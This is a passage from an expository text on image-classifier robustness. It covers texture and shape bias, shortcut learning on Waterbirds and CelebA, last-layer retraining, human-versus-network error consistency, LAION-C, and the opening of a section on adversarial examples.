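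In AlexNet, shape remained easier to read out than texture through all the convolutional layers. Shape then became harder to read out in the fully connected layers, while texture became easier. In ResNet-50, some shape information disappeared at the average-pooling step. Hermann and colleagues conclude that the classification layers remove shape information.

ResNet-50 loses shape information in average pooling, which reduces a 7×7 grid of 2,048 features to 2,048 averages that no longer show where each feature was. Badly chosen weights can't cause this loss, because average pooling has no weights. So the last layer gives little weight to shape, but it also receives less information about shape than the convolutional layers computed.

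### How cropping and other augmentations change texture bias

Hermann and colleagues tested whether CNNs prefer texture because shape is harder for them to learn. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name either the large letter or the small ones in pictures like those described above. The two tasks are equally solvable in principle, since the letters differ only in scale. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet needed less data and time to learn the large letter than the small ones. The researchers therefore looked for the cause in how networks are trained on ImageNet.

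Random cropping is one cause of the networks' reliance on texture. Standard training cuts a random rectangle covering 8% to 100% of each photograph and resizes it to 224 pixels square, so the network rarely receives the whole picture. A small crop from a photograph of a cat may contain plenty of fur but no outline, which makes texture the more dependable cue. When the researchers cropped every picture around its centre instead, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4% and AlexNet's from 28.2% to 37.5%. Accuracy on ImageNet fell by about 6 percentage points for both networks.

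They also altered the appearance of the training images. Colour distortion, blur and noise each raised shape bias, while quarter-turn rotations did not. The effects added up, and each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

| ResNet-50 training | Shape bias | Shape answers | Texture answers | ImageNet accuracy | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% | 22.4% |
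| Colour distortion | 25.8% | 15.3% | 44.2% | 76.9% | 28.1% |
| Blur | 30.7% | 17.2% | 38.8% | 76.8% | 29.0% |
| Noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% | 29.8% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% | 30.9% |
| Changes applied to 75% of images, not 50% | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% | 30.4% |
| Three times as much training | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% | 30.5% |

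The final network gave more shape answers than texture answers, although it had not trained on any stylised pictures. Its share of shape answers more than tripled, so its higher shape bias does not just reflect a loss of texture recognition. However, most of the improvement on sketches came with the first change, colour distortion. The later changes raised shape bias from 26% to 62% but improved accuracy on sketches by only about 2 points.

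Changing the architecture mattered less. Replacing ResNet-50's convolutions with local attention, in which nearby positions exchange information according to their content, lowered its shape bias from 23.2% to 20.2%. Self-supervised training with SimCLR, which uses heavy augmentation and no labels, gave a higher shape bias of 37.0%. The augmentation was probably responsible, because a network trained on labels with the same augmentation reached 40.4%.

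These experiments retrained the whole network each time, so they can't show whether augmentation adds shape features or only gives more weight to existing ones. Distinguishing the two requires keeping the features fixed and changing only the weights on them.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

Researchers have run that experiment mostly on Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They made it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of forests, lakes or the sea. The network must classify each bird as a waterbird, such as a gull or a pelican, or a landbird. In the training images, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background.

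| Group | Training images |
|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 |

A rule that used only the background would classify 95% of these images correctly but misclassify every image in the two small groups. Average accuracy would hide these errors, so researchers report worst-group accuracy, which is a network's accuracy on whichever of the four groups it classifies worst.

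In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) first tested how a network performs when the background is removed. They trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on a version of Waterbirds and tested it on the same birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training images with a matching background | Birds on scenes | Birds on grey |
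|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

Even the network that had never trained on birds in the wrong surroundings could classify birds on a plain grey background almost perfectly. Its scores on ordinary test images were close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and for the background alone. The network therefore still recognised the bird when the background outweighed it in the total score.

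When Kirichenko and colleagues reversed the task so that the network had to identify the background, it relied on the bird as a shortcut. Its worst-group accuracy was 77.4% on complete images and 93.1% on backgrounds alone. This counts against the idea that backgrounds are always easier for networks.

### Group DRO and last-layer retraining

Group DRO, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, tries to prevent the problem during training. Standard training minimises the average loss over all images, to which 56 waterbirds on land contribute very little. Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group instead:

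max over groups *g* of (average loss in group *g*).

The program keeps a weight for each group and increases it when the group's loss is high, so that images from that group have more effect on the network.

Sagawa and colleagues found that this isn't enough for a large network, which can memorise the 56 exceptions. Once every group's training loss is close to zero, there is no worst group left to improve. On CelebA, the celebrity photographs used earlier to study hair colour, Group DRO with ordinary settings scored 41.1% on the worst group, the same as standard training. The researchers had to stop the network from fitting the training images perfectly, either by penalising large weights heavily or by ending training early. With careful tuning, Group DRO then reached 91.4% on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% for standard training.

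Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network in the standard way, then replaced its last layer with a new one trained on a small set of held-out images. This set had equal numbers of images from all four groups, so the background didn't predict the bird. They left the rest of the network unchanged, so the new layer is in effect a linear probe whose output is the network's prediction.

| Method | Images that need a background or gender label | Waterbirds, worst group | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst group |
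|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | none | 74.9% | 98.1% | 46.9% |
| Just Train Twice | held-out images, for tuning | 86.7% | 93.3% | 81.1% |
| Group DRO | all training images, and held-out images for tuning | 91.4% | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| Last-layer retraining | held-out images, for training the layer and tuning | 92.9% | 94.2% | 88.3% |

(Just Train Twice uses a first network to find images that are probably exceptions, and gives them more weight when training a second.)

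Last-layer retraining matched Group DRO with far fewer labels for the shortcut. When the researchers retrained every layer on the small balanced set, worst-group accuracy was only 35.6%, so that set could not have taught the network about birds by itself. When they varied the settings for the original training, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before last-layer retraining but was always between 88.0% and 93.1% afterwards, so the settings affected how the network used its features much more than how useful those features were.

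Group DRO's advantage over standard training came mostly from how it weighted features, rather than from learning better ones. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* by retraining the last layer of both kinds of network. On Waterbirds, Group DRO scored 90.6% and standard training 68.8% before retraining. Afterwards, they scored 90% and 91.1%. On six image or text datasets, no special training method kept a lead of more than 1 or 2 points after the same retraining.

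### Where the bird features came from

The Waterbirds result is weakened because ImageNet includes many birds, so a network pretrained on it already has most of what it needs to recognise them before training on data that contains the shortcut. When Kirichenko and colleagues started from random weights instead, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%, barely better than guessing between two classes. When they used an ImageNet network without training it on Waterbirds, a new last layer reached 88.7%.

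CelebA is better evidence than Waterbirds that a network can learn the intended feature alongside a shortcut. For a network trained on CelebA from random weights, retraining the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 39.8% to 85.0%. Kirichenko and colleagues think the results on the two datasets differ because CelebA has about 163,000 training images and Waterbirds has 4,795.

### When the intended feature can't be recovered

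They also trained a small CNN from random weights on handwritten digits, grouped into five classes, each with its own typical colour. The more reliably the colour predicted the class, the less a new last layer could recover.

| Training images with the typical colour | Worst group, standard training | Worst group, new last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
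| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

A network trained without any link between colour and class scored 94.5%. So almost all the information about the digits was recoverable at a correlation of 95%, but a substantial part was missing at 100%. Some of the 77.3% might come from features that the CNN would compute even with random weights.

The joined images of Shah and colleagues, with a digit above a photograph of a car or truck, are a harder case. When the digit and photograph always agreed in training, a probe could not recover the photograph's class well. Kirichenko and colleagues found that its accuracy on the cars and trucks was about the same as the 61.4% reached by a probe on a network trained only on the digits. The network trained on the joined images had apparently learned almost nothing about vehicles from them. When the digit was wrong in 1% of the training images,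 probes recovered the class with high accuracy.

When items of clothing replaced the vehicles, probes did well even when the digit was a perfect shortcut. This doesn't show that the network had learned anything about clothing from those images, because a probe on the digits-only network did about as well, scoring 92.1%.

Training can even make a feature harder to recover. Hermann and Lampinen trained AlexNet on artificial objects whose shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly. Colour was almost perfectly recoverable from the trained network, but shape was harder to recover than from an untrained one. When shape and texture were the two perfect cues, texture was harder to recover than shape. In other experiments, an easy feature suppressed a harder one that predicted the label more reliably.

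A few counterexamples can thus make a large difference. Without any, a network may represent the intended feature only if that feature is fairly simple or was already learned in earlier training.

### Removing one shortcut can strengthen another

Waterbirds has one deliberate shortcut, but ordinary photographs contain many. Li and colleagues (2023) found that reducing a network's reliance on one shortcut can increase its reliance on another, as *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) recounts. They named this problem the "Whac-A-Mole Dilemma".

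A small extension of the linear classifier from the section on training shows how this can happen. Suppose the intended feature has size 1 and two shortcuts have sizes 3 and 2, and all three always indicate the correct class. Gradient descent makes each weight proportional to the size of its feature, so the features contribute to the margin in the ratio 1 to 9 to 4, or about 0.36, 3.21 and 1.43 at a training margin of 5. If the smaller shortcut then indicates the wrong class in a test image, the margin falls to about 0.36 + 3.21 − 1.43 = 2.14, and the classifier is still right.

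If the larger shortcut is erased from the training images and the classifier is trained to the same margin, the intended feature contributes 1 and the smaller shortcut contributes 4. On the same test image the margin is 1 − 4 = −3, so the classifier is wrong. The intended feature gained from the repair, but four fifths of the erased shortcut's contribution went to the smaller shortcut.

*MiMu* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce transformers' reliance on several shortcuts at once, suggests that a weak shortcut may sometimes make a model rely less on a strong one. It leaves how shortcuts interact as an open problem.

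Balancing the data for every shortcut at once would avoid the dilemma, but the number of groups grows quickly. Two bird types and two backgrounds make four groups. Two bird types and ten cues with two values each would make 2,048, and Waterbirds has fewer than 5,000 training images. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) notes that researchers usually test whether a repaired model avoids the known shortcut, but not whether it now uses a meaningful feature.

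### Shortcuts that nobody has labelled

All the successful repairs so far depend on somebody knowing, at least approximately, what the shortcut is. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as glasses. Group DRO still scored 78.9% on the worst-performing of the original groups, compared with 86.7% using the correct label and 37.8% for standard training.

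Some methods try to avoid group labels by treating a network's mistakes as a sign that a shortcut has failed. Kirichenko and colleagues describe a later version of last-layer retraining that gives more weight to held-out images with a high loss, so it doesn't need a balanced set. They also cite a 2023 comparison in which their own method performed best on average on benchmarks where the shortcut was unknown. But they warn that nearly all methods, including those that don't train on group labels, use them to choose settings. This is easy on Waterbirds, because its held-out images are deliberately balanced. Sagawa and colleagues expect tuning to be harder and noisier in practice, where the held-out images may be as skewed as the training images.

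*Peel, Don't Whack* cites a proof that no method can always identify shortcuts without outside information, because two causal processes with different stable features can produce exactly the same training data. The star-and-moon images are a simple example of this.

Researchers increasingly get outside information from images that a generative model has edited to change a suspected shortcut. These edits cover only some shortcuts, so the whac-a-mole problem returns. According to *Peel, Don't Whack*, researchers have lacked a theory of when this problem occurs.

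### How much of the fragility is in the representation

In cases like Waterbirds and CelebA, most of the failure comes from the weights in one layer, and retraining that layer on a modest number of balanced images can correct it. The claim that networks trained on labels lack robust representations is therefore too strong for these cases. Failure on an out-of-distribution test is, on its own, poor evidence that a network hasn't learned the intended feature.

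Retraining the last layer works less well for texture bias. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on stylised photographs, and its shape bias rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on such photographs gives a shape bias of 81.4%. If the texture preference came only from the last layer, retraining that layer should have closed most of the gap. Pooling may partly explain why it didn't, since the last layer receives only the information that remains after that step.

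Their results also show that Shape-ResNet was the best of the earlier networks at detecting objects, despite a shape bias of only 20.5%. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that it had learned better shape features, although its last layer still favoured texture. That is plausible, but other benefits of the extra training could also explain the better detection.

Overall shape remains the strongest candidate for a feature that is missing rather than unused. A probe may need only some pieces of contour to name the shape in a cue-conflict image, so its success doesn't show that the network encodes how the parts fit together. The visual anagrams test sensitivity to that arrangement directly, but they score only the network's final answers. Probing label-trained networks on the anagrams, before and after pooling, would help show whether they fail to compute the arrangement or compute it but lose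 it before the decision.

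## Whether newer models have closed the gap with people

In the 2018 experiments, people recognised noisy, blurred and warped pictures much more accurately than three convolutional networks did. Researchers have since trained networks with different architectures and training goals, on hundreds of times as many images, and several of these networks now classify distorted pictures as accurately as people do. Equal accuracy doesn't show that a network recognises objects the way people do, because the two could misclassify different pictures. A comparison also has to examine which pictures each one gets wrong.

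### Measuring agreement on errors

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Kristof Meding and Wichmann compare observers picture by picture. Two accurate observers agree on most pictures even if their errors have nothing to do with each other, so the comparison needs a baseline. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors are unrelated, both will be right or both will be wrong on a share

*c*ₑ = *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)

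of the pictures. If the observed share is *c*, their error consistency is

*κ* = (*c* − *c*ₑ)/(1 − *c*ₑ).

If two observers each get 95% of the pictures right, they would agree by chance on 0.95² + 0.05², or 90.5%, of them. If they actually agree on 93%, their error consistency is 0.025/0.095, or about 0.26. On 1,000 pictures, each observer makes 50 errors, and 93% agreement means they share 15 of them, compared with the 2.5 expected by chance.

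*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meyen and colleagues, 2025) offers a more intuitive reading of *κ*. Suppose two observers are equally accurate, and one copies some answers from the other and gives the rest independently. *κ* is the share it would have to copy to produce the observed agreement. In the example, that share is about a quarter.

The measure records only whether each answer is right or wrong. If one observer mistakes a cat for a dog and another mistakes the same cat for a truck, they count as agreeing. Two observers can also make errors on the same pictures while using different methods, just as two different sorting programs can return the same list.

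### Networks resemble each other more than they resemble people

*Beyond accuracy* compares ten people with sixteen ImageNet-trained CNNs and with CORnet-S, a network that feeds signals back to earlier stages as the brain does. CORnet-S ranked first on Brain-Score, a benchmark of how well networks match data from primate brains and behaviour. The table shows results for the cue-conflict images, on which only the shape's category counts as correct.

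| Pair | Error consistency |
|---|---|
| People with people | 0.331 |
| AlexNet with people | 0.080 |
| ResNet-50 with people | 0.068 |
| CORnet-S with people | 0.066 |
| CORnet-S with ResNet-50 | 0.711 |

Although CORnet-S has feedback connections and a high Brain-Score, its errors were no more like people's than those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. It made almost the same errors as an ordinary ResNet-50.

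The low error consistency between networks and people is less striking given that a difference in accuracy limits how high it can go. People chose the shape on about 78% of the cue-conflict images and ResNet-50 on 18%, so they had to disagree on at least 60% of them. They could agree on at most 40% and would agree on 32% by chance, so their error consistency could be at most about 0.12. The measured value of 0.068 is more than half of that, and its distance from 1 largely reflects how rarely ResNet-50 chose the shape.

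The same calculation gives a ceiling of about 0.05 for ResNet-50 on edge drawings, where it got 14% right and people got 87%. On silhouettes, where the accuracies were 54% and 75%, the ceiling is about 0.55. The networks' measured error consistency with people was also almost zero on edge drawings and higher on silhouettes, where networks with higher ImageNet accuracy came closer to people.

This problem doesn't arise with ordinary ImageNet photographs, because people and networks both got about 96% of them right. On these photographs, the networks with higher ImageNet accuracy made errors that were less like people's. But only two people took part, and there were few errors to compare.

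The similarity among networks is the more reliable result, because their accuracies were close enough to allow high consistency values. On all three kinds of altered image, networks were more consistent with each other than people were. The highest value, 0.793, was for DenseNet-121 and ResNet-18, which differ greatly in depth and in how their layers connect. Combining several such networks into a single classifier therefore helps less than it would if their errors were independent.

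### Fifty-two models on seventeen kinds of image

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) extended the comparison to newer models. The 2018 study had shown different pictures to different people, so its data could not be used to check whether people fail on the same ones. Geirhos and colleagues therefore repeated its twelve distortions, showing the same pictures to four people per distortion. They added sketches, stylised photographs, edge drawings, silhouettes and cue-conflict images, for a total of 17 datasets, 90 observers and 85,120 answers. As before, people saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, so they might do better with more time.

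The 52 models included 24 standard CNNs trained on ImageNet, eight self-supervised networks, five adversarially trained networks and five vision transformers. The rest were trained on much more data: six BiT-M CNNs on 14 million images, two SWSL CNNs on 940 million, Noisy Student on 300 million, and CLIP on 400 million images and their captions. Geirhos and colleagues released the data and code as a benchmark, model-vs-human, so that others could test new models the same way.

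The table gives averages over all 17 datasets for some of the models. The averages leave out undistorted pictures and distortions so strong that people scored below 20%.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy Student | 300 million | 82.9% | 0.169 |
| Large vision transformer | 14 million | 73.3% | 0.206 |
| CLIP | 400 million | 70.8% | 0.281 |
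| Large vision transformer | 1.3 million | 70.6% | 0.222 |
| SWSL, ResNet-50 | 940 million | 67.7% | 0.211 |
| SimCLR, widest version | 1.3 million | 67.7% | 0.179 |
| BiT-M, ResNet-101 | 14 million | 67.2% | 0.252 |
| Small vision transformer | 1.3 million | 57.9% | 0.216 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 55.9% | 0.208 |
| ResNet-50, strongest adversarial training | 1.3 million | 50.1% | 0.240 |

Noisy Student and the large transformer trained on 14 million images were more accurate than people on average. The best models beat people on 12 of the 17 datasets. People still did better on sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images. Wichmann and Geirhos note that no model came close to people on blurred images.

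The gap in error consistency remained. Error consistency between people was about twice that between people and CLIP, the best model on this measure. Noisy Student, the most accurate model, made errors less like people's than an ordinary ResNet-50 did. This may again be partly due to a difference in accuracy, since Noisy Student was more accurate than people.

### What the amount of data changed

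More training data had the largest effect on accuracy. ResNet-50 scored 55.9% after training on ImageNet and 67.7% after training on 940 million images, but its error consistency with people barely changed, from 0.208 to 0.211.

That average combines two different patterns. On the twelve datasets where the best networks were more accurate than people, more robust networks did not make more human-like errors. On the five where people were still more accurate, a network's accuracy predicted its error consistency with people almost perfectly, and networks trained on more data did better on both. On sketches, some of these networks made errors more like people's than like those of standard networks.

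Some of the pattern on those five datasets follows from how error consistency is calculated. A network that is much less accurate than people can only reach a low error consistency, and that limit rises as its accuracy approaches theirs. A rise in both accuracy and error consistency is therefore weaker evidence of a human-like method than it appears. Higher accuracy still doesn't guarantee higher error consistency, since a network can match people's accuracy and fail on entirely different pictures.

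### Architecture and training goal

A large vision transformer trained on ImageNet alone scored 70.6%, compared with 62.1% for the best standard CNN. A small one scored 57.9%, about the same as a deep ResNet. When Geirhos and colleagues fitted a regression to all 52 models, the amount of data was a strong predictor of accuracy, but architecture had no significant effect except in combination with the amount of data. Transformers did have a small but significant advantage in error consistency.

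Self-supervised training seemed more promising because children also learn to recognise objects with few labels. The computer scientist Yann LeCun had compared intelligence to a cake, with unsupervised learning as the cake itself and supervised learning as only the icing. But the eight self-supervised networks mostly behaved like supervised ones. The exceptions were three versions of SimCLR, which did well on noise, low contrast and pictures filtered to leave only fine detail. Geirhos and colleagues found the same robustness in supervised networks trained with the same augmentation, so the robustness came from the augmentation rather than from training without labels.

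The adversarially trained networks were five ResNet-50s that differed in the strength of this training. The stronger the training, the more the network relied on shape and the worse it performed on images with random damage such as noise, so this is another case in which a higher shape bias did not bring robustness. A 90-degree rotation alone led to a 50% drop in accuracy. From the weakest training to the strongest, average accuracy fell from 54.5% to 50.1%, but the errors became more like people's, with error consistency rising from 0.178 to 0.240.

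CLIP did well on every measure, and Geirhos and colleagues tried to find out why. The amount of data can't be the whole answer, because Noisy Student had a comparable amount and low error consistency. Better labels apparently aren't the whole answer either, because a ResNet-50 trained on CLIP's labels for all of ImageNet was no more robust than an ordinary one. Matching images with captions wasn't enough, since a version of CLIP built on a ResNet-50 did poorly on nearly everything. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that CLIP's training goal and its transformer architecture work well only together. The experiments don't settle whether the captions helped in a way that relabelling could not reproduce, as a caption carries more information than a class name.

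### Why different networks make the same errors

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that networks agree because they learn the same shortcuts from the same images. If so, changing the training data should alter a network's errors more than changing its architecture. They tested this by comparing an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with four other networks.

| ResNet-50 compared with | Sketches | Stylised photographs | Edge drawings | Silhouettes | Cue-conflict images |
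|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, same data | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50 trained on stylised photographs | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| Small vision transformer, same data | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet with 9-pixel patches, same data | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

The ResNet-50 was more consistent with a different architecture trained on the same data than with another ResNet-50 trained on stylised photographs, though the difference was tiny on silhouettes. It was also more consistent with a transformer than with a BagNet, which can't learn any rule that depends on more than a small patch of the image. Both results fit the idea that networks learn the same shortcuts if they are flexible enough to do so.

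These numbers don't prove that the networks share a shortcut. The network trained on stylised photographs is far more accurate on such images than the ordinary one, and this difference alone lowers their error consistency. The BagNet is also much less accurate than the other networks. Even where the networks agree, they may have learned the same useful features of the intended solution rather than a shared shortcut.

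### How much of the ranking is noise

Until 2025, researchers usually reported error consistency without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues estimated the margin by bootstrapping. They drew *N* pictures at random from a set of *N*, allowing repeats, recalculated the score, and did this thousands of times. The range that contains the middle 95% of the scores is the confidence interval.

These intervals are wide. For a true value of 0.5 and 400 pictures, the interval spans about 0.2, which is roughly the difference between people and networks in the 2021 study. Each distortion at each strength had between 160 and 640 pictures. Comparisons are even less reliable when accuracy is very high or very low, because *κ* is zero whenever one observer gets everything right, whatever the other does.

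Averaging over many distortions and observers reduces the noise. When Klein and colleagues bootstrapped the entire model-vs-human calculation, people were still clearly more consistent with each other than any model was with people. But each model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. The difference between the two ResNet-50s, at 0.208 and 0.211, is therefore not meaningful, though the CLIP transformer's lead is more credible.

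The overall order was fairly stable. Klein and colleagues compared the original ranking with the bootstrapped ones using Kendall's *τ*, the share of pairs of models that keep their order minus the share that swap. The average was 0.88, which means that 94% of pairs kept their order, not the 88% that they report. The pairs that swapped were mostly close neighbours, which readers of a leaderboard are likely to compare. On Brain-Score, which uses the same human data, a CLIP transformer again came first, but any of the top ten models could have been second.

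Klein and colleagues also worked out how unequal accuracy distorts the measure. If people's accuracy is *p*, the model's is *q*, and the model copies a share *s* of people's right and wrong answers, then

*κ* = *s* × 2*p*(1 − *p*)/(*p* + *q* − 2*pq*).

When *p* = 0.5, the fraction equals 1 whatever *q* is, and *κ* equals the share copied. Experimenters could therefore make scores comparable across models by choosing pictures that people get right half the time. In practice, Klein and colleagues recommend an accuracy of around 75%, which keeps the observers motivated, and at least 1,000 pictures. Most of the 2021 datasets have that many in total, but the benchmark calculates *κ* separately for each strength of a distortion, using far fewer pictures each time.

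### Distortions that are new to web-trained networks

An o.o.d. test is out of distribution only relative to a particular training set. ImageNet contains mostly clean photographs, so the noise, blur, fog and compression in ImageNet-C were new to networks trained on ImageNet. A network trained on hundreds of millions of web images, many of them grainy, blurred or badly compressed, may do well on ImageNet-C because it has already learned from similar distortions. Geirhos and colleagues raised this possibility for CLIP in 2021. They thought CLIP's training data probably included many greyscale and low-contrast images but probably did not include eidolon distortions or cue-conflict images.

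Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a collection of 400 million web images, and easily found pictures resembling those in ImageNet-C. They then designed six distortions that should be rare even on the web, and applied each at five strengths to ImageNet photographs from 16 broad categories. To check that the distorted photographs can be recognised, they further trained a large CLIP-based transformer on 336,000 photographs with the same distortions.

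| Distortion | What it does to the picture | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | replaces each tile with a small picture of similar colour | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | redraws it as bent line segments | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | shifts strips and colours sideways | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | brightens and darkens alternate squares | 88.2% | 97.8% |
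| Geometric shapes | covers parts with circles, squares and stars | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | covers parts with patches of other images | 24.6% | 67.4% |

Li and colleagues give two further reasons to think these distortions are newer to web-trained networks than those of ImageNet-C. Networks are less accurate on them, and by one measure of the distance between collections of images, LAION-C is further from the web images (about 70) than ImageNet-C is (about 40). Both results could instead reflect more severe distortion, since a stronger version of a familiar blur would also lower accuracy and increase the distance. The extra training is better evidence because it raised accuracy on vertical lines from 51% to 94%, which shows that the pictures still contained enough information to identify the object but the network had not yet learned to use it.

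Li and colleagues compared the best person with the best of 58 models on each type of distorted picture. Nineteen people classified the pictures in the laboratory and gave 11,400 answers. They had 2.5 seconds to view each picture instead of the usual 200 milliseconds, and could earn a bonus for doing well. The best person and the best model did about equally well on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, though people beat every model at the strongest setting of vertical lines. The best model was far ahead on stickers, geometric shapes and the checkerboard.

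This is strong evidence that the accuracy gap of 2018 has closed for the best models, and that familiarity with the distortions isn't the only reason. But the choice of distortions affects the size of the lead. Li and colleagues picked them after trying a larger set, and tuned each one so that either people or a vision transformer would fail at the highest strength. Comparing the best of 58 models with the best of 19 people also slightly favours the models. The typical model did much worse than the best one.

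Error consistency between models and people ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as in 2021. Li and colleagues conclude that the models have become more accurate without becoming more like people, and that they probably use many cues at once, including the background. A sticker or a star may hide a bird but leave the sky around it visible, and the sky still predicts "bird" because the pictures come from ImageNet. LAION-C's distortions are out of distribution, but its pairings of objects and backgrounds are not, so a network can do well on it while still relying on a background shortcut.

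Li and colleagues also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024 that accept text and images, and report that LAION-C was a significant challenge for them too. OpenAI and Google have since released far more capable models, so this result is a poor guide to the multimodal models of 2026. In a 2026 study, Kato, He and colleagues found that none of the networks they tested matched people's pattern of successes and failures.

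### Are networks models of human vision?

Many vision scientists use networks trained on photographs as models of how people recognise objects. Bowers and colleagues (2022) criticised this practice in *Deep problems with neural network models of human vision*. Linsley and Serre's *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023) summarises their argument as a claim that networks often reach human accuracy through features and strategies that differ in kind from people's. Bowers and colleagues trace this difference to the networks' architecture and suggest that vision science might have to move on from such networks altogether.

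Wichmann and Geirhos accept much of the evidence but are less pessimistic. They call networks "promising—but not yet adequate" models of how people recognise objects at a glance. They use a thought experiment to show how deep the differences go. One could collect one set of pictures that people recognise easily and networks get wrong, such as objects from slightly odd angles, and another set that networks do well on and people fail. If people and networks recognised objects in a similar way, it would be impossible to fill both sets.

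In the experiment that produced the odd angles, eight networks mostly scored between 70% and 80% on standard photographs. On unusual views of the same kinds of object, most scored below 20% and the best scored below 50%. The experimenters had searched for the views that were hardest for networks, so these figures overstate how often an ordinary change of angle causes an error. But people have no trouble with the examples shown.

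Wichmann and Geirhos think the two camps disagree partly because they want models for different purposes. One purpose is prediction, and no earlier kind of model predicts the correct label for a photograph nearly as well as a deep network. Another is explanation, and a network with millions of parameters explains little, since it replaces one system nobody understands with another. They prefer to treat current networks as statistical models, which map inputs to outputs, rather than mechanistic ones, whose parts correspond to known processes in vision. On this view, the same network can be good for one purpose and useless for another, which a single leaderboard rank doesn't show.

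They are also wary of claims about what networks can never do. If AlexNet fails to learn a task with one dataset and one loss, other networks might still succeed. They apply the same reasoning to feedback connections, which many vision scientists consider essential. Any network that runs a feedback loop for a fixed number of steps can be rewritten as a deeper network without feedback that computes the same thing. Feedback may save neurons and energy, but its absence can't make a task impossible in principle. This weakens the case that the architecture is to blame, although an architecture that can compute a solution may still be very unlikely to learn it.

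Linsley and Serre agree with Bowers and colleagues that the mismatch is real, and argue that it is getting worse. Their evidence comes from ClickMe, an online game in which people highlight the parts of a picture that matter for recognising the object. Players covered about a quarter of ImageNet, and their choices were very consistent. They marked the faces of animals and the wheels and headlights of cars. Linsley and Serre compared the regions people marked with the regions that influenced each network. In a picture of a hare, people marked the head, while a vision transformer also relied on the grass. Across networks, agreement with people has begun to fall as ImageNet accuracy rises.

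This does not necessarily contradict the 2021 finding that networks trained on more data make more human-like errors on some images, because the studies measure different things. ClickMe concerns which parts of an ordinary photograph a network uses, while the 2021 gains appeared on sketches, silhouettes and other images where networks had previously failed. On ordinary photographs, the small comparison in *Beyond accuracy* also found that more accurate networks made less human-like errors. A network that already recognises almost every hare can gain its last few points of accuracy by using the grass in the background.

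Linsley and Serre disagree with Bowers and colleagues about the cause. They blame the training images and the training goal, because people learn from a moving, three-dimensional world rather than from labelled snapshots. The 2021 comparisons give this view some support, since changing the training images altered a ResNet-50's errors more than changing the architecture did. But that experiment shows only that training data can make networks differ from one another, which doesn't establish that better data would make them more like people. Linsley and Serre suspect that training on first-person video has helped little so far because the collections are small, and they propose generating unlimited three-dimensional scenes instead.

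Their most direct evidence is that adding the ClickMe maps to the training of existing networks made them rely on regions more like those people choose, which shows that the architectures can learn to use such regions. But the training rewarded agreement with the maps, so higher agreement is partly to be expected. A harder test would check whether the networks also fail on the same distorted pictures as people, since their training doesn't reward that.

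## Adversarial images and other images that only networks misread

Noise and blur make objects harder for both people and networks to recognise, but researchers can also build images that mislead only networks. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, distinguish two ways a network can fail on such images. It may be too sensitive, changing its answer after a change people barely notice, or too invariant, keeping its answer after a change that makes people see a different object.

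The same picture can be an example of either failure, depending on the photograph it started from. Suppose a network labels a picture "dog" but people see a cat. If the picture started as a photograph of a cat, the network changed its answer when it shouldn't have. If it started as a photograph of a dog, the network should have changed its answer but didn't.

### Changes that people barely notice

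In an adversarial example, someone has changed an image slightly to make a network misclassify it, and researchers usually define "slightly" by a limit on every pixel. If *x*ᵢ is one of the colour values in the original image, on a scale from 0 to 255, and *x*ᵢ′ is the same value after the change, the limit is

|*x*ᵢ′ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ *ε* for every *i*.

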